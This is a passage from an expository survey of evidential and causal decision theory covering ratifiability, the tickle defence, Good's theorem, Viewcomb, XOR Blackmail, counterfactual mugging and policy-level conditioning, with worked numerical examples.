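Eells and Sober replied that an agent should see her slips as random with respect to the outcome. If she thought that her act would match the outcome however she deliberated, she would have no use for a theory of rational choice. They added that EDT goes wrong only to the extent that such a theory does not apply. Armendt doubts that a theory of rational choice can apply by degrees, and says that even if it can, EDT still fails in problems where standards of rational choice apply to a considerable degree. The prisoner's case supports him. She does what she decides 99 times in 100, so her deliberation clearly has a point, yet her rare slips reverse EDT's ranking.

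A better reply is to rank decisions instead of movements. As with the farmer who turns on her own sprinkler, staying silent by decision and staying silent by accident are different events, and the prisoner is choosing only between deliberate acts. Armendt grants for the sake of argument that the prisoner's self-knowledge screens off her twin's decision from her own. If so, under EDT she should decide to confess. That answers the objection about slips, but it also reverses EDT's advice from before she examined herself, which was to stay silent. Many evidential theorists count that earlier advice as a strength of their theory.

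### Ratifiability

Jeffrey drew the distinction between deciding and doing in a different way. He suggested that an agent should choose an act that she would still prefer on the supposition that she had decided on it. Schwarz gives the condition in general form: an option is *ratifiable* if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. For the smoker who knows nothing about her desires, the values are as follows, if a failure to carry out her decision would tell her nothing more about the lesion:

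| Supposition | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| She has decided to smoke | −64.9 | −74.9 |
| She has decided to abstain | −19.6 | −29.6 |

On either supposition she would prefer to smoke, so only smoking is ratifiable. She doesn't have to look for a craving, because her supposed decision already provides the unfavorable evidence that smoking would. The same reasoning applies to an agent facing a 90% reliable predictor. If she supposes that she has decided to take one box, she values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $901,000. If she supposes that she has decided to take both, the values are $100,000 and $101,000. She prefers taking both in either case, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

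The twins' slips are a more serious problem for this rule than for the tickle defence, because the rule compares the value of carrying out a decision with the value of accidentally doing something else. Suppose both twins have decided to stay silent. Staying silent is then worth about −1.0 to the first twin, while confessing by accident is worth −4.5, because her twin has probably made the same slip. If both have decided to confess, silence is worth −1.7 and confessing −5.0, as before. So only silence is ratifiable, although Jeffrey had hoped the condition would lead EDT to the causal theorists' answer.

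Skyrms (1990) raises a different difficulty in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey's theory treats both acts and states of the world as propositions, but Skyrms argues that one can define ratifiability within it only after reintroducing a distinction between the two. An evidential theorist who adopts the ratifiability condition therefore loses some of her freedom to divide up the possibilities.

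Ratifiability can also disagree with both theories. Armendt discusses a problem from Eells and William Harper in which a nearly perfect predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose act C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

EDT recommends C, whose news value is about 4, compared with 3 for B and 1 for A. But if the agent supposes that she has decided on C, she would rather do A, and if she supposes that she has decided on A, she would rather do B. Only B is ratifiable. CDT recommends B if her credence that the predictor forecast C is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is above 1/2. Eells and Harper think B is the right answer. Armendt thinks it is clear that someone who starts out 60% confident that the predictor forecast C should choose A, and he rejects ratifiability as a test of rational choice.

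In problems like this, which act is best depends on the forecast. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* concludes that the defence fails in such problems even if deliberation removes every correlation that doesn't reflect a perceived causal influence. When one act is dominant, removing those correlations settles which act the theory recommends. Otherwise the recommendation still depends on how likely the agent thinks each forecast is, and deliberation may have changed those probabilities.

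Self-knowledge can also change CDT's advice. *Egan and Agents* discusses Andy Egan's case of Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths but is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him and dying is worth −100. If he is 1% confident that he is a psychopath, CDT gives pressing a value of 8.9 and not pressing a value of 0. EDT conditions on pressing, which might make him 90% confident, and so gives pressing −89. If Paul notices that he is strongly inclined to press, and this alone makes him 90% confident, CDT also gives pressing −89, and both theories advise against it. The agreement may not last, since deciding not to press would make him less confident that he is a psychopath, and CDT could then favor pressing again.

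### When the cause affects reasoning

In 2010 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a case in which introspection seems useless. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* discusses it at length under his name for it, Newcomb's Soda. The subjects of a double-blind trial drink one of two sodas and then choose an ice cream. One soda produces a strong but entirely subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Anyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000, and anyone who picks vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. If each soda is equally likely and 90% of subjects pick the matching ice cream, then

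V(chocolate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000

EDT recommends chocolate and CDT recommends vanilla. The values and the threshold are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor. The essayist sides with EDT and points out that if the match were 99.9999%, a million people who picked chocolate would collect about a thousand times as much as a million who picked vanilla.

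A commenter answered that the high match rate shows hardly any of the other subjects were using decision theory. Someone who had settled on EDT or CDT before the trial and stuck to it would pick the same ice cream whichever soda she drank. If many subjects were like that, the soda would not predict their choices well. So anyone who chooses by reasoning should regard herself as an exception and should not treat her choice as evidence about which soda she drank.

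The essayist replied that the soda might affect which decision theory people find convincing, drawing chocolate-soda drinkers to evidential reasoning and vanilla-soda drinkers to causal reasoning. This would explain the match rate even if every subject reasoned carefully. But then finding EDT convincing is itself evidence about which soda the agent drank. If 90% of chocolate-soda drinkers and 10% of vanilla-soda drinkers find EDT convincing, an agent who finds it convincing can be 90% confident that she drank the chocolate soda before she picks an ice cream. If the soda affects her choice in no other way, her pick tells her nothing more. Choosing chocolate then has an expected value of $900,000 and choosing vanilla $901,000, so EDT recommends vanilla. If everyone who found EDT convincing worked this out, they would all pick vanilla and the stated match rate couldn't hold, so it has to come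 mainly from subjects who don't work it out.

*The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, another forum discussion, includes the suggestion that the question is ill defined if the lesion affects people's ability to reason, since they may be unable to carry out some strategies. This objection is fair if the lesion leaves people no choice. But if an influence only makes one line of reasoning more tempting, the agent can still ask what to do, and the temptation she feels is part of her evidence.

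Yudkowsky also argued that an evidential agent who could commit to a choice before drinking would choose vanilla, since her commitment would be no evidence about which soda she would get. The essayist disagreed, assuming that the other subjects had also committed in advance and that 90% of their choices had still matched their sodas. But if the organisers hand out the sodas at random after everyone has committed, nothing in the story could make the choices match the sodas that often.

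### Does the defence lead to two-boxing?

If self-knowledge removes the correlation between choice and lesion, it may also remove the one between choice and forecast in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey once thought so. As Huttegger presents Jeffrey's view, an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of her deliberation. At the start, her choice is evidence about the forecast. By the end, she knows her own mind so well that choosing would give her almost no further evidence about the forecast, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

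Skyrms objected that deliberation may never get that far. In his model, the agent has a credence, c, that she will take both boxes, and she keeps revising it towards whichever act currently has the higher news value. As before, EDT favours one box if the probability that the box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If this gap never changes, she will almost always end up one-boxing. To represent self-knowledge, Skyrms made this gap shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

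Suppose the gap is 3.2 × c × (1 − c), where c is her confidence that she will take one box. This invented formula makes the gap 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. From there, she leans further towards one box until she is about 99.97% confident of taking it. At that point the gap is 0.001 and the two acts tie. If she became any more confident, taking both boxes would look better and she would drift back, so she stays where she is, in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She reaches two-boxing only if she starts out more than about 99.97% confident that she will two-box. One-boxing is impermissible under CDT, so the theories still disagree.

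Eells answered by giving the agent a sense of urgency that makes her avoid indecision late in her deliberation. Huttegger thinks this adds too much, because that urgency isn't part of the preferences that EDT uses. He changes the second assumption instead. In his model, the agent keeps learning about her own inclinations whether or not she is close to a decision. This learning shrinks the gap, which doesn't reopen once it has closed.

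For example, if the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection, she leans towards one box through the first nine rounds, which bring the gap down to about 0.0016. After the tenth round it is about 0.0008, and she begins to lean towards both boxes. She never switches back, and she ends up certain that she will two-box. With one further assumption, she also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

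Huttegger argues that this is the better model because it is strange to stop thinking just because two acts have the same expected value. As long as her choice is still evidence about the forecast, she may have more to discover. He also finds that Skyrms's state of indecision is fragile, since any slight further reduction in the gap moves her towards two-boxing. The result doesn't depend on exact speeds or formulas, but it does require that reflection keep closing the gap. The mathematics shows what follows if her beliefs and desires come to contain all the evidence her choice could give her about the box, but whether they do depends on her and the predictor.

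### A predictor who knows more than the agent

Huttegger accepts that a fully informed description of an agent's beliefs and desires sometimes fails to screen off her choice from the predictor's forecast. Deliberation can cycle without producing information, and the agent may believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. Her choice is then still evidence about the forecast, and EDT may still recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

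He argues that such an agent isn't acting with *integrity*, which means choosing purely on the basis of her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. She believes something else also influences what she does, so she has to regard herself partly as an observer would. This isn't irrational, but he thinks agents who act with integrity are the natural subject of decision theory, and that EDT and CDT agree about them in Newcomb's problem. His claim is weaker than Ramsey's thesis that an agent's present choice is never evidence for her about the past. He adds that a causal agent who lacks integrity is also in an awkward position, because she takes both boxes without believing that her reasons alone determine her choice, and so may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

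Integrity has to be nearly perfect for the reconciliation to work with the usual stakes. Suppose that after all her reflection, hidden influences leave the opaque box 0.2 percentage points more likely to be full if she takes only that box than if she takes both. That difference is worth $2,000 and the transparent box holds $1,000, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. In the smoking case, the lesion's hidden influence would have to leave a gap of more than 10 percentage points for EDT to recommend abstaining. EDT therefore recommends both smoking and one-boxing to someone whose self-knowledge leaves a 5-point gap in both problems.

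The predictor might also forecast by running through the reasoning she is about to do. She may know all her beliefs and desires, and the rule she follows, and still not know what they imply until she has worked it out. Until then, each conclusion she might reach is evidence about the forecast. Once she has reached one, the act itself gives her no new evidence, as Jeffrey said, but by then she has chosen. An evidential theorist who favours one-boxing can therefore hold that the relevant values are those the agent assigns to the acts before she reaches a conclusion.

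## Why would an evidential agent pay not to learn something?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT takes one box if she doesn't know what is in the opaque box, and both if she does. EDT also recommends that she pay a large sum to avoid finding out. Most people assume that free information can't make a decision worse, and this is provable under some natural conditions, but EDT violates one of them.

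### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that gathering evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility if the evidence is free. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms credits Savage with a 1954 version and reports that Ramsey sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a racehorse, Red Rum. A $1 bet gains $1 if he wins and loses $1 if he doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bettor is 50% confident of a win, so the bet is worth nothing to her. A tipster now offers a free forecast. She thinks he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and his forecast would move her confidence to 70% or 30%. If she listens, she will bet only after a favourable forecast, and her prospects are worth

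0.5 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1) + 0.5 × 0 = $0.20

The tip may turn out to mislead her, but before hearing it she should expect to gain by listening. If she thought the tipster was guessing, the tip's expected value to her would be zero, and it could never be negative.

For the general proof, suppose that exactly one of the possible results of looking will occur. For each possible result E, let EU(A given E) be the expected utility of act A once she has learned E.

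Value of choosing now = the largest, over all A, of the sum over E of P(E) × EU(A given E)

Value of looking first = the sum over E of P(E) × the largest, over all A, of EU(A given E)

If she chooses now, she has to choose one act for every result. If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result, which is at least as good for that result as the act she would have chosen now. The weights P(E) are the same in both lines, so the second total can't be smaller. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total net income, which does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on the whole country.

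Skyrms spells out several assumptions that the proof needs. Looking must not change the facts. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to check that it is. In a similar example from Pruss (2026), someone who will bet on how much fuel is in a car starts the engine to read the gauge, which burns some of the fuel. The agent must also expect to revise her beliefs by conditionalization and then choose the act she considers best. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him draw the opposite conclusion from every experiment. The prisoner has good reason to avoid experiments.

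None of this explains what happens in Newcomb's problem. Looking into the opaque box doesn't alter its contents, and the agent can be sure that she will reason perfectly afterwards.

### Where the proof fails for EDT

Good's proof gives each result the same weight, P(E), whichever act the agent is considering. EDT conditions on the act:

V(A) = the sum, over all E, of P(E given A) × V(A given E)

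If her acts are evidence about what she would see, the weights differ from act to act, and the comparison between the two lines no longer goes through. Schwarz's blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* identifies a condition that EDT needs here:

P(E given that she looks) = P(E given that she does A without looking), for every A and E

The bet on Red Rum meets this condition because betting is no evidence about what the tipster will say. Newcomb's problem doesn't.

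The failure is easier to understand by looking at how an agent can expect her credences to change. An agent who is about to learn something can't expect her credence in a proposition to rise or fall on average. In the barometer example, the chance of a storm is 38% before anyone reads the needle. The reading will raise it to 70% with probability 0.42 or lower it to about 15% with probability 0.58, which averages to 38%. Skyrms treats this agreement between present and expected future credences as the mark of a real learning experience. Ulysses expects the sirens to convince him that the rocks are safe, and he doesn't regard that as learning.

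Credences *conditional on an act* need not average out this way. For example, an agent who is evenly undecided in Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor has credence 0.5 that the opaque box is full.

| | Before looking | After seeing it full | After seeing it empty | Average after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(full), one box | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P(full), both boxes | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
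| V(one box) | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| V(both boxes) | $101,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

Her credence that the box is full is 0.5 now, and she expects it to average 0.5 after she looks, as it should. But her credence that it is full *given that she takes one box* is 0.9 now, and she expects that to average 0.5 later. She therefore expects looking to lower the value of one-boxing by $400,000 on average and raise the value of two-boxing by the same amount. These expected changes would violate Desire Reflection, a principle from *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) that forbids preferences one foresees reversing.

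Her probabilities are still coherent. The later values average 0.9 if she weights the two things she might see by their probabilities given that she takes one box (0.9 and 0.1), but 0.1 if she weights them by their probabilities given that she takes both. Good's proof requires a single set of weights, and no single set gives both averages.

### Viewcomb

Wells turns this into a decision problem called Viewcomb. The boxes and the predictor are as before, but the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, and she must pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether she would take one box or both.

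Suppose she knows that she will follow EDT throughout. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking is evidence that the predictor predicted this and left the opaque box empty. If she pays the fee to avoid looking, she will take one box, which is evidence that the opaque box is full.

V(look) = V(both boxes) = $101,000

V(pay) = V(one box) − fee = $900,000 − fee

EDT therefore recommends paying any fee below $799,000 to avoid looking. This is the difference between the news values of one-boxing and two-boxing, since she will take both boxes if she looks and only one if she doesn't. With a 60% reliable predictor the limit is $199,000, and with a 99% reliable one it is $979,000. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she pays nothing.

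Good's formula gives a very different value for looking. If the agent is confident that she will pay and then take one box, her credence that the box is full is about 0.9, and the formula values looking at 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $901,000. A causal theorist can accept that figure. Schwarz makes the same point with a nearly perfect predictor and says the result is clearly wrong for EDT, because looking would be strong evidence that the box was empty.

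The twins in the prisoner's dilemma are in a similar position. With an 80% chance of a match, silence was worth −2.4 and confessing −4. An evidential prisoner may know that she will confess once she hears what her twin did. If prisoners who are told still match their twins 80% of the time, she should accept up to 1.6 extra years in prison to avoid hearing it.

When information is imperfect, a small improvement in its accuracy can sharply lower its value to an evidential agent, because the improvement changes what she will do. In the earlier calculation, a light signalled the contents of the box, and EDT switched to two-boxing when the light was wrong less than about once in 8,900 readings. If the light is wrong once in 8,000 readings, the agent will take one box whatever it shows, so she is indifferent to seeing it. If it is wrong only once in 10,000 readings, she will take both boxes whatever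 it shows, and she should pay up to $799,000 to keep it covered.

### Predicting one's own choice

The fee depends on what the agent expects of herself. Let q be her credence that she will take both boxes if she looks, and suppose the predictor is 90% reliable either way. Then

V(look) = q × 101,000 + (1 − q) × 900,000 = 900,000 − 799,000 × q

and the most she should pay is $799,000 × q. If she is certain that she will take both, this is the full amount. If she is only 50% confident, it is $399,500. Someone who assumed that she would stick to one box because she prefers it now would have q = 0 and would pay nothing. She would then look, find that she preferred both boxes after all, and probably be looking at an empty one.

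The agent who pays is the one who understands herself better, whom Wells calls "reflective". Because of what she knows about herself, she judges that the information would harm her. She would have no reason to pay if she could trust herself to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing an empty box, but EDT and CDT agree that leaving it would be foolish.

Information about her own mind can be unwelcome for the same reason. The tickle defence assumed that the smoker already knows her desires. Suppose she doesn't, but could find out by a few minutes of honest introspection. With the figures used earlier, and with smoking worth 10 to her whatever she discovers, she would smoke in either case. If introspecting is no evidence about the lesion, her chance of cancer is then 50%:

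V(introspect, then smoke) = 10 − 50 = −40

V(abstain without introspecting) = −29.6

EDT advises her not to look into herself, and to give up as much as 10.4 to avoid it, which is more than smoking is worth to her. Skyrms raises this difficulty for defences of EDT that appeal to self-knowledge and ratifiability. He argues that even if deliberation would remove the misleading correlation, an evidential agent may assign a negative value to deliberating that far. If she uses EDT to decide how long to deliberate, she may stop before the defence applies. A defender has to say that rational agents already have this self-knowledge, or that they ought to acquire it whatever its news value. The second answer adds a requirement that EDT doesn't supply.

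### Is she behaving like an ostrich?

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out that Lewis based his charge about the ostrich on Newcomb's problem. The charge seems to fit Viewcomb better, since there the agent pays not to see. Suppose she pays the full $799,000. If the box is full, she ends up with $201,000 instead of the $1,001,000 she would have had by looking and taking both boxes. If it is empty, she loses $799,000 instead of gaining $1,000. She is $800,000 worse off in either case.

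But Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's point that an agent can be like an ostrich in several senses, some of which apply to every standard decision theory, while others don't apply even to EDT. The sense Ahmed prefers is directly manipulating one's own beliefs, such as by swallowing a pill that makes one think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because the agent evaluates it with her current credences, and her taking it is evidence only that she will think everything is fantastic, not that anything is.

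By that standard, the agent in Viewcomb isn't an ostrich, because she isn't trying to spare herself a disappointment. She values ignorance only while it can still affect her choice. Once she has taken her one box and can no longer change her mind, she has no reason to pay even a dollar to keep the lid on.

This suggests a defence, which Isaacs and Levinstein set out using a variant they call Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1, and the predictor is good at forecasting both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take. At the start, she would most like to keep her dollar and commit to taking one box later. Since she can't commit, she pays the dollar to prevent a later choice that she now thinks would be a bad one. People often take steps to prevent their own bad choices, and this isn't usually considered hiding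 from the facts.

The comparison with ordinary precautions is weaker than it looks. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects the sirens to give him false beliefs, and people hand over their car keys because they expect to be drunk. The agent in Viewcomb expects her later self to want the same things, reason correctly, believe only truths about the box and know more than she does now. Wells finds it anomalous that a theory should make her hope not to follow it under those conditions. An evidential theorist can reply that the two selves disagree because they have different evidence, and that each chooses correctly given what she knows. This reply is consistent and answers the accusation of self-deception, but it won't persuade a causal theorist, who thinks the later self is right and the agent has paid $799,000 to avoid making the right choice.

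Isaacs and Levinstein accept that paying in Optional Newcomb protects the agent from a later choice she now opposes. They think Lewis's charge succeeds in a different case, where a prisoner who has lost track of time pays to tamper with a signal even though no later decision depends on that signal.

### Other agents who refuse free information

EDT isn't the only theory on which free information can be unwelcome. One much-discussed example is the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a rational agent to care about the spread of an option's outcomes as well as their average. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of her chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent the function might be the square, so that a 50% chance counts for only 25%. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*,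 works through a choice between two lotteries for an agent of this kind:

| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

At the outset, A scores about 0.28 and B about 0.14, so she prefers A. Now she can find out for free whether state 3 obtains. If it does, both lotteries pay nothing. If it doesn't, A scores about 1.11 and B about 1.22, and she will switch to B. Looking would therefore leave her with B's prospects, which she currently ranks lower, so she prefers not to look. (Someone who maximised ordinary expected utility would choose B all along.)

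Buchak's agent and the evidential agent both expect to apply their own rule correctly after looking, and both foresee that it will then favour an option they now rank lower. Before looking, a large chance of getting nothing decided the matter for Buchak's agent, and what her choice indicated about the box decided it for the evidential agent. Looking removes the deciding consideration in each case.

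Other failures come from the evidence, not the rule for choosing. Ahmed and Salow discuss an unmarked clock that an observer can read only approximately. In Ye's simplified version, the hand points at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a glance shows only that it is at its true position or one of the two neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 2, the observer learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3, and becomes two-thirds confident that the number is odd. If it is at 3, she becomes two-thirds confident that it is even. Suppose she can bet on odd or even, winning 40 cents if she is right and losing 60 if she is wrong. Before looking, she would decline both bets. After looking, she will always take the losing bet. She can't correct for this by working out what her glance told her, because on this view of perception she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. Some philosophers reject that view. Good's proof doesn't cover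 this case because it assumes that the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive, and here they overlap.

Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing rules for how such agents choose.

Philosophers disagree about whether CDT can also tell an agent to avoid free information. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for every main version of CDT, as long as the results of looking tell the agent only about the state of the world. Schwarz thinks the proof still fails with this restriction, and offers a counterexample. An agent will choose a black box or a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if the predictor expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if not. The agent is 50% confident of each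 prediction. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which CDT values at $1. If she looks, she will realise that the predictor probably foresaw this, and she will take the black box. CDT values that at only 50 cents, because it holds her present credences fixed. It therefore tells her to pay up to 50 cents not to find out whether it is raining. So causal theorists can't claim that their agents never refuse free information. But this case needs a predictor who rewards people for not looking, while the predictor in Viewcomb is concerned only with the choice of boxes.

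Ahmed and Salow suggest that the truth in "look before you leap" is a principle about acts rather than learning. A rational agent will always accept a free chance to make her act *depend* on the answer to a question in any way she likes, including not at all. Having this chance is at least as good as not having it, because she keeps all her original options. The principle also accounts for Viewcomb. An evidential agent would accept a free machine that inspected the opaque box and then followed instructions she had already given it, since she could tell it to take one box regardless of the contents, an option worth $900,000 to her. Looking for herself doesn't give her that option, because she would take both boxes once she saw the contents.

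## Should the agent choose a plan before it learns its situation, or an act afterwards?

An evidential agent who would pay not to look into the opaque box would gladly send a machine to look in her place if she could program it first. Her instructions to the machine are a *policy*, a plan that specifies an act for each piece of information she might receive. She evaluates a policy using what she knows before the information arrives, and an act using what she knows afterwards, so EDT can recommend a policy and later recommend against carrying it out.

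In most decisions this doesn't happen. Before the examiners spoke, the student's best plan was to study unless they announced that everyone would pass. When they did announce it, EDT advised her to take the evening off, as the plan did. The news value of a policy is

V(policy) = the sum, over all E, of P(E | policy) × V(the policy's act for E | E and policy)

where E stands for each thing she might learn. Suppose that the probability of learning E is the same whatever her policy, and that what happens after E depends only on what she does after E. Then she can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each E separately, and she will never want to depart from it. The examiners don't consult her plans before making announcements, so the student meets both conditions. Predictors can break either one.

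### A million dollars in plain view

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing the second box full*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the example to Gary Drescher and make the predictor 99% reliable. She has four policies:

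| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

Before she looks, the second policy has the highest news value. If she then sees a full box, EDT tells her to take both boxes, as it does whenever she knows what is inside. A predictor who knows she follows EDT will foresee this and leave the box empty, so she sees the million only when the predictor errs.

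CDT also recommends two-boxing here, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people agree with it. They argue that the same people usually give a different answer to Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem with the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can spot lies 99% of the time will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, she is safe whether or not she pays, so EDT and CDT both advise her to keep her money. If she knows in advance that she will do so, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her to die.

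Many people think she should pay, but the example doesn't make clear why. The hitchhiker has made a promise to someone who saved her life, and if breaking it would bother her more than losing $1,000, EDT already tells her to pay. An unmanned rescue vehicle that relies on the same forecast but has no use for the money would be a cleaner comparison, and the intuition in favour of paying is probably weaker there.

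### A letter about termites

In the transparent problem, EDT and CDT both depart from the better plan. XOR Blackmail is a case where only EDT does. (XOR is a logician's term for "one or the other but not both".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do on receiving a letter that demands $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

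1. The house has termites.
2. She would pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. Yudkowsky and Soares give no probability for the termites, so suppose it is 1%.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

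Her policy determines whether she gets a letter when the house is sound or when it has termites, but it doesn't affect how often the house has termites. If her policy is to pay, she gets a letter only when the house is sound, which costs her $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Before any letter arrives, EDT therefore advises a policy of refusing, and she would pay up to $990 to bind herself to it.

Once the letter has arrived, only two combinations remain. Either she pays and the house is sound, or she refuses and it has termites:

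V(pay) = −1,000

V(refuse) = −1,000,000

Under EDT, she should now pay, even if the demand were $900,000. A homeowner with that policy would lose $901,000 on average. Under CDT, she should refuse, since paying won't remove any termites.

The result also holds with a fallible predictor. Suppose the forecasts are right 90% of the time, whatever she would do and whether or not there are termites. Given the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.1% if she pays and 8.3% if she refuses, so EDT advises paying. It advises paying whenever the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time. People who pay still do worse on average than people who refuse. With the 90% reliable predictor, the difference is $892.

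*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* has an earlier version of XOR Blackmail, in which a researcher has read the source code of a wealthy stock-trading program, and the possible problem is a scandal instead of termites. Isaacs and Levinstein count XOR Blackmail as support for Lewis's charge that EDT behaves like an ostrich, though they think their own case of the prisoner and the signal supports it better.

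Yudkowsky and Soares add that the homeowner pays even if she knows herself perfectly, and that neither the tickle defence nor ratifiability can prevent this. This is right if the predictor foresees her act infallibly, including any slips. But suppose the predictor relies on a settled disposition that she can also recognise in herself, and that people occasionally act against their dispositions by accident. If she finds that she is disposed to pay, the letter means that the house is sound, and refusing would save her $1,000. If she finds that she is disposed to refuse, the letter means that the house has termites, and paying would only add to her loss. She should refuse in both cases. Under the same conditions, self-knowledge leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an evidential theorist can't use it to refuse the blackmailer and still expect to one-box.

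### Paying for a coin that has already landed

In the transparent problem and XOR Blackmail, the agent's policy changes how likely she is to see a full box or a letter. *Counterfactual mugging* violates the other condition. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it forecast that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin lands heads, she is certain that she won't get the $10,000, so she should keep her $100 according to both EDT and CDT.

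An agent who leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem at least gets a million dollars. An agent who pays the mugger loses $100, and she knows that the events in which her policy would have been rewarded did not happen.

### Can EDT condition on the whole plan?

An evidential agent might try to avoid these reversals by treating her entire plan as evidence, instead of only her next act. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends EDT in two natural ways to agents who act and observe in turn. In the *action-evidential* form, the agent predicts her next observation by conditioning on her past and the act she is about to take. In the *policy-evidential* form, she also conditions on everything she would do later. CDT has only one extension, because setting her future acts by intervention gives the agent no evidence about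 what she will observe before them.

Their example extends the toxoplasmosis version of the smoking case. An agent can pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite that makes people fond of cats. If he doesn't, he may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to stroke it. The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because his plan not to stroke any kitten he meets is already evidence that he is healthy. The action-evidential agent doesn't count that evidence until he meets a kitten, so he sees the doctor.

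Here is how this can happen, with invented figures. Of 1,000 people who skip the doctor, 500 have the parasite. Infected people seek out cats, so all 500 meet a kitten, and 400 stroke it. Of the 500 healthy people, 50 meet a kitten and 10 stroke it. Untreated illness has a utility of -10, stroking a kitten 1, and seeing the doctor -3. Choosing whether to see the doctor is no evidence about the parasite. An agent of either kind who meets a kitten should leave it alone, because 100 of the 140 people who leave it alone are infected, compared with 400 of the 410 who stroke it.

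The action-evidential agent expects to meet a kitten with probability 0.55, and then to have a 100/140 chance of illness:

Expected cost of skipping the doctor = 0.55 × (100/140) × 10 ≈ 3.9

The policy-evidential agent compares himself with everyone whose conduct fits his plan, including the 450 people who never met a kitten. That is 590 people, of whom 100 are infected:

Expected cost of skipping the doctor = (100/590) × 10 ≈ 1.7

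With the doctor's fee at 3, the first agent goes to the doctor and the second stays at home. Which agent is more willing to pay the doctor depends on how likely healthy and infected people are to meet a kitten. If both groups were equally likely to meet one, and stroked it at the same rates as before, the policy-evidential agent would be more willing to pay.

Neither form lets the agent stick to the better plan in the transparent problem. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be *time consistent*, which means that each act it prescribes must be the best one at the time of acting, given everything the agent has observed by then. They use this condition to explain why a policy-evidential agent can't make rain less likely by planning to do something bizarre if it rains, since the agent would have no reason to carry out the plan if it did rain. The same condition excludes a plan to leave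 the $1,000 behind, because both forms favour taking it once the agent sees the full box. Conditioning on a whole policy is therefore different from choosing a policy before making an observation and keeping to it afterwards.

### Binding oneself in advance

An agent who foresees that she will abandon a good plan can try to make abandoning it impossible or expensive. Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that costs $300,000 and obliges the signer to pay $2,000 if she two-boxes. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an evidential agent doesn't need the contract because she will one-box anyway. A causal agent will sign it if the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast, since her signature can then influence the forecast.

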